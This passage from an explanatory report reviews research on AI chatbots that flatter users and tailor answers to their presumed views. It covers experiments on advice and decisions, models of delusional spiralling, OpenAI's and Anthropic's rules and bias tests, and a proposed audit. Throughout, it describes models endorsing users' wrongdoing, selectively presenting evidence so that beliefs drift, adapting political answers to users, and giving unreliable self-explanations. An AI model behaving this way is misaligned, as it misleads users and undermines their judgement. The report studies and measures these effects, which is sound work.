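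The choice of questions may matter as much. Abboud and colleagues asked only about international crimes. The systems in Timoneda's study didn't change their answers with the user's politics on the nearest equivalent, Nazism, but did on abortion. A fairer comparison would use questions about a milder national dispute, such as fishing rights, and include asking the model which answer it expects the user to prefer.

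If models do respond to whatever best predicts a user's opinions, then in a country divided as sharply by religion or region as the United States is by party, mentioning a church or a home town might have the same effect as a party label. The Catalan results show that accommodation isn't limited to American politics, but those users stated their opinions outright. None of these studies tested a religious or regional label alone.

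Accommodation also appeared in models from American, Chinese and French companies, including open models that anyone can download. Shared training methods explain this better than a plan to win over a particular country. A company that has never adapted its chatbot to any market may still be giving users different answers depending on their politics.

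## Whether users prefer agreement and what it does to them

A company gains from giving each user a different answer only if users like the result and come back. Whether they do is the main factual dispute between those who expect competition to reward flattery and those who expect competition to punish it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 bear directly on this dispute, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

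### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which is excessive approval of a user's actions and self-image. A chatbot can flatter a user in this way even while contradicting her, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with the assurance that she did what was right for her.

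The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's voters had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

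Cheng and colleagues summarize this by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points. It also depends on how they built the test. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because they picked only posts that voters had condemned. The rates for advice and harmful actions leave out the majority of replies, which neither approved nor disapproved. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

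Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested what this approval does to people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit voters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The table shows how much approval, compared with disapproval, changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

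| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
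| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people 10–28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. It raised their rating of the reply's quality by 9–15% and their trust by 6–9%, and made them about 13% more likely to say they would come back. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

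A warmer or more mechanical tone made no measurable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, half the participants believed a person had written the reply. People trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Telling people they are talking to an AI would therefore probably do little to protect them.

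### Thirty decisions with a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 used in an earlier economics study. Using an existing set kept the researchers from picking tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's values, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount.

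Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to a standard chatbot for up to four minutes, or talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 produced the replies.

The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured how much a conversation changed the distance between people who had leaned toward a higher choice ("up") and those who had leaned toward a lower one ("down"):

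$$\Delta = \text{change}_{\text{up}} - \text{change}_{\text{down}} = -0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

Talking to the chatbot brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the 1.03 gap between them without a chatbot. The standard deviation is that of choices among people who decided alone. The estimated effect brought the groups closer in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, on how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, gave even marginal evidence of the opposite effect. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

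Sycophancy still mattered. With the added instruction, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared (−0.03). Conlon and Schwardmann think a mildly flattering chatbot still mentions things people have overlooked, and that this outweighs the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

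Using a chatbot also made people more certain of their choices, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that it had informed them. This interpretation is convincing for tasks where accuracy also improved. In tasks that depend on personal values, nobody can check the answer, and flattery alone could make people more certain. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the standard one did, but apparently improved accuracy less.

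After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and chose whether to keep it or switch to a different one for a later task. The extra sycophancy lowered perceived usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03. It also lowered the share who chose to keep the chatbot by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, but this result is only marginally significant. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share by more than 5 points. A company trying to win over these participants would have done better to improve its model than to make it more flattering.

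Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy shows no clear upward trend among models released since 2024. This is evidence against the idea that companies are competing to flatter users more and more, though it is also consistent with every company having already settled on the amount of flattery its customers like.

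### Different comparisons, tasks and measures of demand

The two teams compared flattery with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with one that told people they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Nobody can tell how much, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann did have a group without a chatbot, but when they measured demand, they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one.

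*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with a neutral chatbot, made by having a second model call remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one. The measures differ slightly from Cheng's, but the result suggests that the disapproving AI produced a good part of Cheng's effect.

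Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people discuss a personal problem with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the agreeing one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

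| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the flattering chatbot | A disapproving one | A milder but still flattering one | A neutral and a challenging one |
| Subject | Personal conflicts | 30 mostly economic decisions | A personal problem |
| Measure of demand | Stated intention to return | Choice of a later chatbot, which took effect for 1% of people | Stated choice among three |
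| Result | People preferred flattery | People slightly preferred less of it | A majority preferred flattery |

All three results are consistent with people liking a moderate amount of agreement. They prefer it to criticism or deliberate neutrality, but they see no use for a chatbot that only cheers them on. Mullainathan and Shleifer describe newspaper readers who treat slant the same way. If this is right, competition would lead companies to flatter users only up to a point, though that amount could still do harm.

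The subjects of the conversations probably explain more of the difference in effects. Someone working out a tax bill can learn how taxes work from a chatbot, but a chatbot's only information about a quarrel comes from the user, and the other person isn't there to object. A quarrel also threatens the user's view of herself. Conlon and Schwardmann found no less moderation in their moral tasks, so moral content alone doesn't seem to make people vulnerable. But deciding how much to send a stranger is less personal than deciding whether to apologize to a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may work differently where people's identity is at stake, as it often is in politics.

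Of the three measures of demand, only theirs gave participants' choices real consequences, and these were small. Participants had a 1% chance of getting the chatbot they chose, for one more conversation in a paid study. None of the three teams measured whether people would return to a chatbot on their own time. The A/B test before the GPT-4o update did measure this, and the more flattering version did better.

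### What people want from political answers

In a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, members of both parties preferred unslanted answers. The survey collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. But members of each party rated answers that leaned their way more highly than members of the other party did, according to Free Systems.

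The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more likely to consider using the model. The increase in interest was modest among Republicans. They had seen the most left-leaning slant in the original answers, so they may have liked the neutral ones either for being neutral or for being closer to their own views.

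People may also call an answer neutral because they agree with it. Cheng's participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people's ratings of an answer as fair, unbiased and worthy of approval rose and fell together. Survey ratings of neutrality therefore partly measure which answers people like.

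Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the slant into the answers. They asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on issues such as abortion and gun control, then showed each of them one AI answer per issue without saying how it had been produced. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Readers' approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of one-sided answers that matched their views. Approval of the balanced answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average.

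This somewhat supports the optimists about competition, because a company could give everyone the same balanced answer and lose little approval. But users still preferred agreement, and preference training can amplify even a small preference.

People may also choose differently when they pick a source before reading any answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots and listed the news outlets each would consult. One list included *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other included Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

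The menu had no neutral option and offered familiar brands rather than agreement, so this apparently strong preference for one's own side may not reflect a wish for agreement. A liberal may pick the chatbot that reads *The Guardian* because she thinks the paper is more accurate. Perceived accuracy also explains much of the appeal of slanted news in the news-demand experiments. It fits the choices of moderates, and of the third of conservatives who picked the left-leaning chatbot, better than a simple wish for confirmation does.

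He and colleagues' other experiment also supports this. In it, 412 people used both chatbots in turn to check political headlines and rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78, and whether the chatbot shared people's politics made little difference. People also accepted wrong verdicts, and their trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called it false.

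The surveys asked people to judge answers, whereas this experiment asked them to choose a supplier, and companies compete on both. A chatbot with a political brand could attract loyal customers who would have been just as happy with balanced answers. Hall, who co-wrote the slant survey, told Harrison that separate models for different political views might make people feel less coerced. He also asked whether it is good for people to use an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

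### More extreme and more certain

The main experiments on how political flattery affects beliefs come from Rathje and colleagues (2025). According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain and their attitudes more extreme. Participants also thought themselves more intelligent and empathetic, and more often "better than average". They rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

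Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje's team studied four highly polarized issues, and that standard models had no effect on people's attitudes toward them. The shifts came from chatbots that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic or to oppose the user. A standard model might therefore do little to polarize users, but a company that made its model more agreeable to please them could polarize them more.

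The economic decisions showed the same pattern, with extra sycophancy removing the benefit of talking to a chatbot. This makes the present level of flattery less alarming, but it also means that the effect on users depends on a setting that companies can change from one release to the next.

### How a careful reasoner can go wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery misleads only people who want to be misled. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they built a mathematical model of a user who has no such wish and updates her beliefs perfectly. They wanted to explain cases in which long conversations with chatbots leave people convinced of outlandish ideas. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

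Suppose a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and they are. In each round she tells the chatbot which way she is leaning, and she says "dangerous" more often the more she believes it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. If she assumes that it picked one at random, a report suggesting danger changes her odds that vaccines are dangerous as follows:

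$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, each report suggesting that vaccines are dangerous multiplies a user's odds of that belief by 1.5, and each report suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she needs only 12 more reports of danger than of safety to become over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which the paper counts as a catastrophic spiral. An impartial chatbot almost never causes this within 100 rounds. A chatbot that always says whatever best supports her latest remark, inventing evidence if necessary, causes it half the time, because her first guess determines which belief it reinforces. Even a chatbot that flattered users in one round out of ten misled significantly more of them than an impartial one.

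Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. When she says "safe", a chatbot that may only select will find at least one supporting item 84% of the time. When she says "dangerous", it will find one 64% of the time. If $q$ is her confidence that vaccines are safe, the share of reports that point to the truth is

$$0.84q + 0.36(1-q)$$

When the user starts at even odds, the chance that a report points the right way is 60%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so nothing looks wrong at first. Once her confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, most of the reports she hears point the wrong way, although every one is true. An early run of misleading reports can therefore lower her confidence so far that later reports tend to lower it further. Mullainathan and Shleifer described similar slant by omission in newspapers, but here the slant changes with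 the reader's beliefs.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot may flatter her, and she estimates from its replies how often it does so. This makes spirals much rarer. If the chatbot can invent evidence, very frequent flattery even protects her, because she notices the pattern and stops listening. A chatbot that flatters only by selecting true evidence is harder to detect, and it misleads warned users more often than one that invents evidence.

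The simulations show that flattery can mislead people who reason well, but they can't show how often it happens. The simulated user gets all her evidence from one chatbot and spends 100 rounds on a single question. A real user might ask her doctor or read a newspaper, and either would break the feedback loop between her beliefs and the chatbot's answers. A second chatbot that also tailored its answers to her would help less.

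Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their model, the chatbot produces examples that fit whatever hypothesis $h$ the user has just proposed, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. Averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis is the same after the chatbot's example $d_1$ as it was when they had seen only the first piece of evidence, $d_0$:

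$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in the hypothesis she started with.

The researchers tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle, in which participants try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them more sequences. When it drew these from a random list that followed the rule, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it chose the sequences by default, only 5.9% did, about the same as when it was told to confirm people's guesses (8.4%).

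A chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent did no worse than the default, at 11.8%. Its choice of examples seems to have mattered more than its compliments. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that supportive arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattering language did. A company could therefore remove the gushing praise that users mocked in the GPT-4o update and still leave the more harmful part of sycophancy in place.

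The puzzle result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot improved accuracy, but their chatbot could explain how to calculate a tax bill, while the one in the puzzle only gave examples. More people also dropped out of the group with random sequences, which could have inflated its success rate, though probably not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

### Three weeks of agreement

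Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, who either had no chatbot or talked 12 times to one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers chose topics that could lead to bad decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could cause harm.

People with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. This may be because friends seemed less understanding by comparison. People with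 the neutral chatbot rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the AI on how understood they felt, while the gap was 0.13 points for those with the agreeing chatbot.

Some of the effects that Rathje's team found didn't appear after three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeing chatbot were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person, and their intellectual humility hadn't changed. The harms that did appear were small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or level off over a year of use.

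The study also gives some evidence on whether people keep using a chatbot. About 84% of those given one completed all 12 conversations, and people were no more likely to quit the challenging chatbot than the agreeing one. But Ibrahim and colleagues paid them to continue, so the result may not hold for subscribers, who pay to use a chatbot.

Every experiment on users in this section recruited Americans or people living in the United States, which is a serious limitation in a dispute about local values. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where social norms differ, and Ibrahim and colleagues think the effects elsewhere could even be the opposite. The nurse in Osaka might find it comforting to hear that she is right to stay where she is, or she might think less of an adviser who ignored her father's side. None of the experiments offered participants a choice between an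 answer that fits their country's values and one that fits their own.

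## Rules and tests for telling adaptation from flattery

A company can adapt its chatbot to a country without flattering people there, but it has to decide in advance which parts of an answer may change. It also needs a way to detect unintended changes, since many of the differences in answers across languages and users seem to come from training. OpenAI has published specific rules for local versions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of political bias.

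### OpenAI's rules for local versions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In its February 2026 statement on localization, OpenAI uses the Spec to make commitments, some of which apply wherever its models run, including in versions for governments. For example, it says it won't let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes.

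OpenAI's other commitments apply only to products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They limit localization to language and tone, and require a notice in each response where the law forces OpenAI to remove content. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds to an answer.

Under these rules, ChatGPT can translate its answer to the Kashmir question and add a legal notice. It can leave something out only if the law requires the omission and ChatGPT tells the user. It can't present the local majority's view as fact or adopt the view a user seems to hold.

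The protection is weaker when a model avoids a whole topic. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that the model can drop when the context suggests it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that localization would never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. But "No topic is off limits", the principle that the model should discuss Tiananmen rather than change the subject, is only a guideline. A local ChatGPT could therefore decline to discuss Kashmir without breaking this promise. Leaving out Pakistan's case and presenting the rest as complete would be harder to justify, because the rule against lying is one level higher and covers deliberate omissions that would change the user's understanding.

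### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. Models therefore have to guess what users want, and being good at this can also make them better at flattery.

In the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, objectivity remains a default, and users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference "merely from what it thinks they want to hear", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This comes close to a ban on tailored sycophancy. A user in Lahore may ask for the best argument that Kashmir belongs to Pakistan and get it, but if he only asks who Kashmir belongs to, his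 location and earlier messages shouldn't decide the answer.

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memory and past conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization. If they ask how the model used their information, it should give a full and accurate account. This may be hard to do, because the Oversight Board found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were unreliable.

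OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms, which could have the opposite effect. In Thailand, for example, not criticizing the king is a social norm as well as a law.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. The 2025 version listed the commitments for consumer products under the same heading, so they presumably still stand.

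OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested compliance with 596 short conversations covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to judge compliance with any single rule well. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the scoring doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in real use.

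On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. The update concerned flattering language, which seemed to matter less in Batista and Griffiths's experiment than the chatbot's choice of evidence.

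### Versions for governments and schools

OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer commitments, including the promise about facts, but doesn't require it. That exception seems to include the Estonian pilot, which runs on ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities. It probably also covers the version for the UAE government. The red lines would still apply, and they might stop a ministry from using its chatbot to discourage voting. It's much less clear whether they would stop the chatbot from praising the ministry's record.

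Someone using one of these versions may not know that anything has changed. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells a user that the policy is contradictory. OpenAI approves of this answer and notes that the user may not know about the instruction.

OpenAI says it allows this because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market, and because anyone can use its consumer products instead. Both reasons make sense for a shopping assistant. But a government that issues a chatbot to its schools has no competitor there, and a pupil who has never seen another answer has little reason to open the ordinary ChatGPT at home.

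Anthropic draws a similar boundary. A footnote in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says businesses using Claude through its API can configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

### What other developers promise

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of making the world less diverse, which is close to the argument for fitting models to local values. It also wants Claude to avoid flattery, to hold back its opinions where informed people disagree because of their values, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. An emphasis on character may work better than rules in situations nobody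 foresaw, but outsiders will find it harder to show that Claude has violated the constitution.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for several perspectives on disputed political questions unless the user asks for one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026.

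xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders read some of the instructions themselves. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, the company blamed instructions that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. This is awkward for any rule that lets tone vary and holds substance fixed. A model told to sound like the user may start to agree with the user.

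OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes the same distinction for personal settings, saying that they tailor how ChatGPT communicates facts without changing the facts. Only testing ChatGPT's answers can show whether this holds in practice.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). They cover 100 topics, drawn mostly from American party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The neutral question about the border is what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version is a claim that the country is being invaded, followed by a question about why the military isn't involved.

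GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a valid reason. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with lower being better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

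OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 100 dealt with politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposite sides, such as one request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped equally well with both, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

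| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. It used system prompts where they were public, so GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, which may have affected their scores. Claude's own system prompt told it to be even-handed. Acknowledging the other side was much less common than treating both sides equally, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5. (Anthropic had first published 28% for Sonnet and corrected it eleven days later.)

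Using its own model to grade rivals could look biased, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. The two models' grades differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.

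Both tests focus on American politics. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, while Anthropic says it didn't assess international politics.

### Why these tests can miss tailored sycophancy

Both tests vary the wording of the request but start every conversation from a blank account, with no earlier information about the user, so they can't detect the kind of accommodation that Timoneda found. They can still detect some flattery, because a slanted question reveals something about the person asking, and OpenAI's grader penalizes answers that amplify the user's slant.

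Another weakness of Anthropic's main measure is that it rewards equal treatment, so a model could score well by arguing enthusiastically for whichever side each user preferred. Equal help is the right standard when people ask for a persuasive essay, but not when they ask for the model's judgement.

Suppose testers score answers about Kashmir from −1 (it belongs to India) to +1 (it belongs to Pakistan). Let $y_I$ be the average answer to users who have said they support India's claim, and $y_P$ the average answer to those who support Pakistan's. Then

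$$\text{lean} = \frac{y_P+y_I}{2} \qquad \text{accommodation} = \frac{y_P-y_I}{2}$$

If a model's answer to every user is that Kashmir belongs to India, its lean is −1 and its accommodation is 0. If the answer is India for Indian users and Pakistan for Pakistani users, then $y_I=-1$ and $y_P=1$, so the model's lean is 0 and its accommodation is 1. The second model would look neutral in an audit that reported only the average lean, even though none of its users got a neutral answer.

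### A fuller test for Kashmir

A fuller test would vary the country, the language and the user separately. Comparing a Hindi speaker in Delhi with an Urdu speaker in Lahore changes all three at once, so it can't show which one changed the answer. Tens of millions of Indians speak Urdu, so testers can use a realistic Urdu question from Delhi to separate language from country.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Most likely cause of a difference |
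|---|---|---|
| Account in Delhi or in Lahore | English, nothing known about the user | Company instructions, filters or local law |
| Hindi or Urdu | Delhi, nothing known about the user | Training text, or weaker training in one language |
| User says he is Indian or Pakistani | Delhi, English | Accommodation of the view the model presumes |
| User supports India's or Pakistan's claim | Delhi, English | Accommodation of the view the user stated |

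Testers would also need to try every combination of city, language and user, because a model might accommodate users only in Urdu, or a filter might operate only in India. They could use three cities (Delhi, Lahore and London), three languages and six kinds of user: one who reveals nothing, one Indian, one Pakistani, and one supporter each of India's claim, Pakistan's claim and independence. Asking 20 times in each of the 54 combinations would take 1,080 conversations, far fewer than the 7,500 in Timoneda's study.

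The testers should record several things about each answer instead of giving it a single score. These are what position the model took, if any, which names it used for the disputed areas, whether it disclosed a legal restriction, and whether it included the basic facts: who governs which part, what each government claims, and that some Kashmiris want independence. The Delhi answer complies with OpenAI's promise if it differs only by a notice about Indian map rules, but not if it leaves out Pakistan's case without a notice.

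The test also needs a question whose correct answer depends on the country, such as whether a publisher may print a map showing the ceasefire line as the border. A model that ignored the user's location would pass every other part of the test but give bad legal advice on this question.

Testers should run all of these tests in the ordinary consumer app, with memory switched on for the users who have a history, because the programming interface may bypass the company's local instructions and filters. They should repeat the tests after each major release, since Grok's treatment of liberals and conservatives changed between versions. Outsiders can't test a version that only officials can use, so the government or the developer would have to give an auditor access.

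### Disclosure and limits on personalization

An audit by the Oversight Board found models less willing to criticize governments that restrict speech. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, whether during training, at release or afterwards. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law.

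The Board's proposed notices go further than OpenAI's. OpenAI promises to tell ChatGPT users about legal removals. The Board wants a notice whenever law, company policy or a formal government request has influenced an answer or caused a refusal. It wants the same for informal pressure, which a company would find easiest to leave out. Each notice would identify the country and the restriction.

Companies would have to base such notices on their own records, not on the model's explanation of itself. No notice can cover a slant that a model absorbed from state media, because nobody can tell which sentences it affected. To address such slants, the Board recommends that companies carry out human rights checks throughout development, from the choice of training data to testing and release, and report and fix what they find. It also asks them to give business and government customers standard documentation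 of the risks. A travel company might have learned from such documentation that a model wouldn't discuss part of the Great Wall.

Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations about its platforms. Other AI companies can ignore them.

In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues proposed a three-tier framework for limiting how far models are tailored to individuals. The law sets restrictions that nobody can remove, the company adds its own within them, and users can customize whatever is left. For instance, a grieving user could ask for religious comfort but couldn't switch off a company rule against false medical claims. Kirk and colleagues support personalization because it can make models more useful to people whom a single default serves badly, but they warn that it can reinforce people's biases and divide society.

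The framework's weakness for local tuning is that, if national law sets the outer limit, a government's ban on criticism of itself fits as well as a ban on fraud. The Board's proposals would help, since those laws would be held to an international standard and users would be told when a law has changed an answer.

### Local values and local prejudices

The main objection to all these rules is that they assume there is a neutral way to tell a local value from a local prejudice. The Osaka nurse's father may want her at home because he values family or because he thinks care is women's work, and he may not separate the two himself. If a chatbot's advice follows his wishes, it could be supporting a Japanese value or helping to keep daughters subordinate.

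OpenAI's own examples have this problem. One concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities trust these councils and mentions that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer that recommends modern courts instead, calling it judgemental and disrespectful of the culture, but a woman who had lost her inheritance in a jirga might well prefer that answer.

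Elsewhere OpenAI tells the model to answer plainly where there is no moral ambiguity, and gives the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The rule is harder to apply to the same question about women. The Taliban, who have banned women's sport, would disagree with most of the world, and somebody has to decide whether that disagreement makes the question contested. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

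Defenders of the rules can concede that no answer is neutral between all values and still keep much of their position, because who governs Muzaffarabad and what causes global warming aren't matters of local values. Developers can also tune a model on values alone, as Agarwal and colleagues did with PLURAL, which protects the facts but doesn't help the nurse.

Another reply is that a test for flattery doesn't need a neutral answer, because it compares the answers different users get. Nobody has to settle the Catalan question to see that DeepSeek's answers depended on who was asking. This is the strongest reply and the reason the fuller test is worth running, but comparing answers won't reveal a prejudice that a chatbot repeats to everyone.

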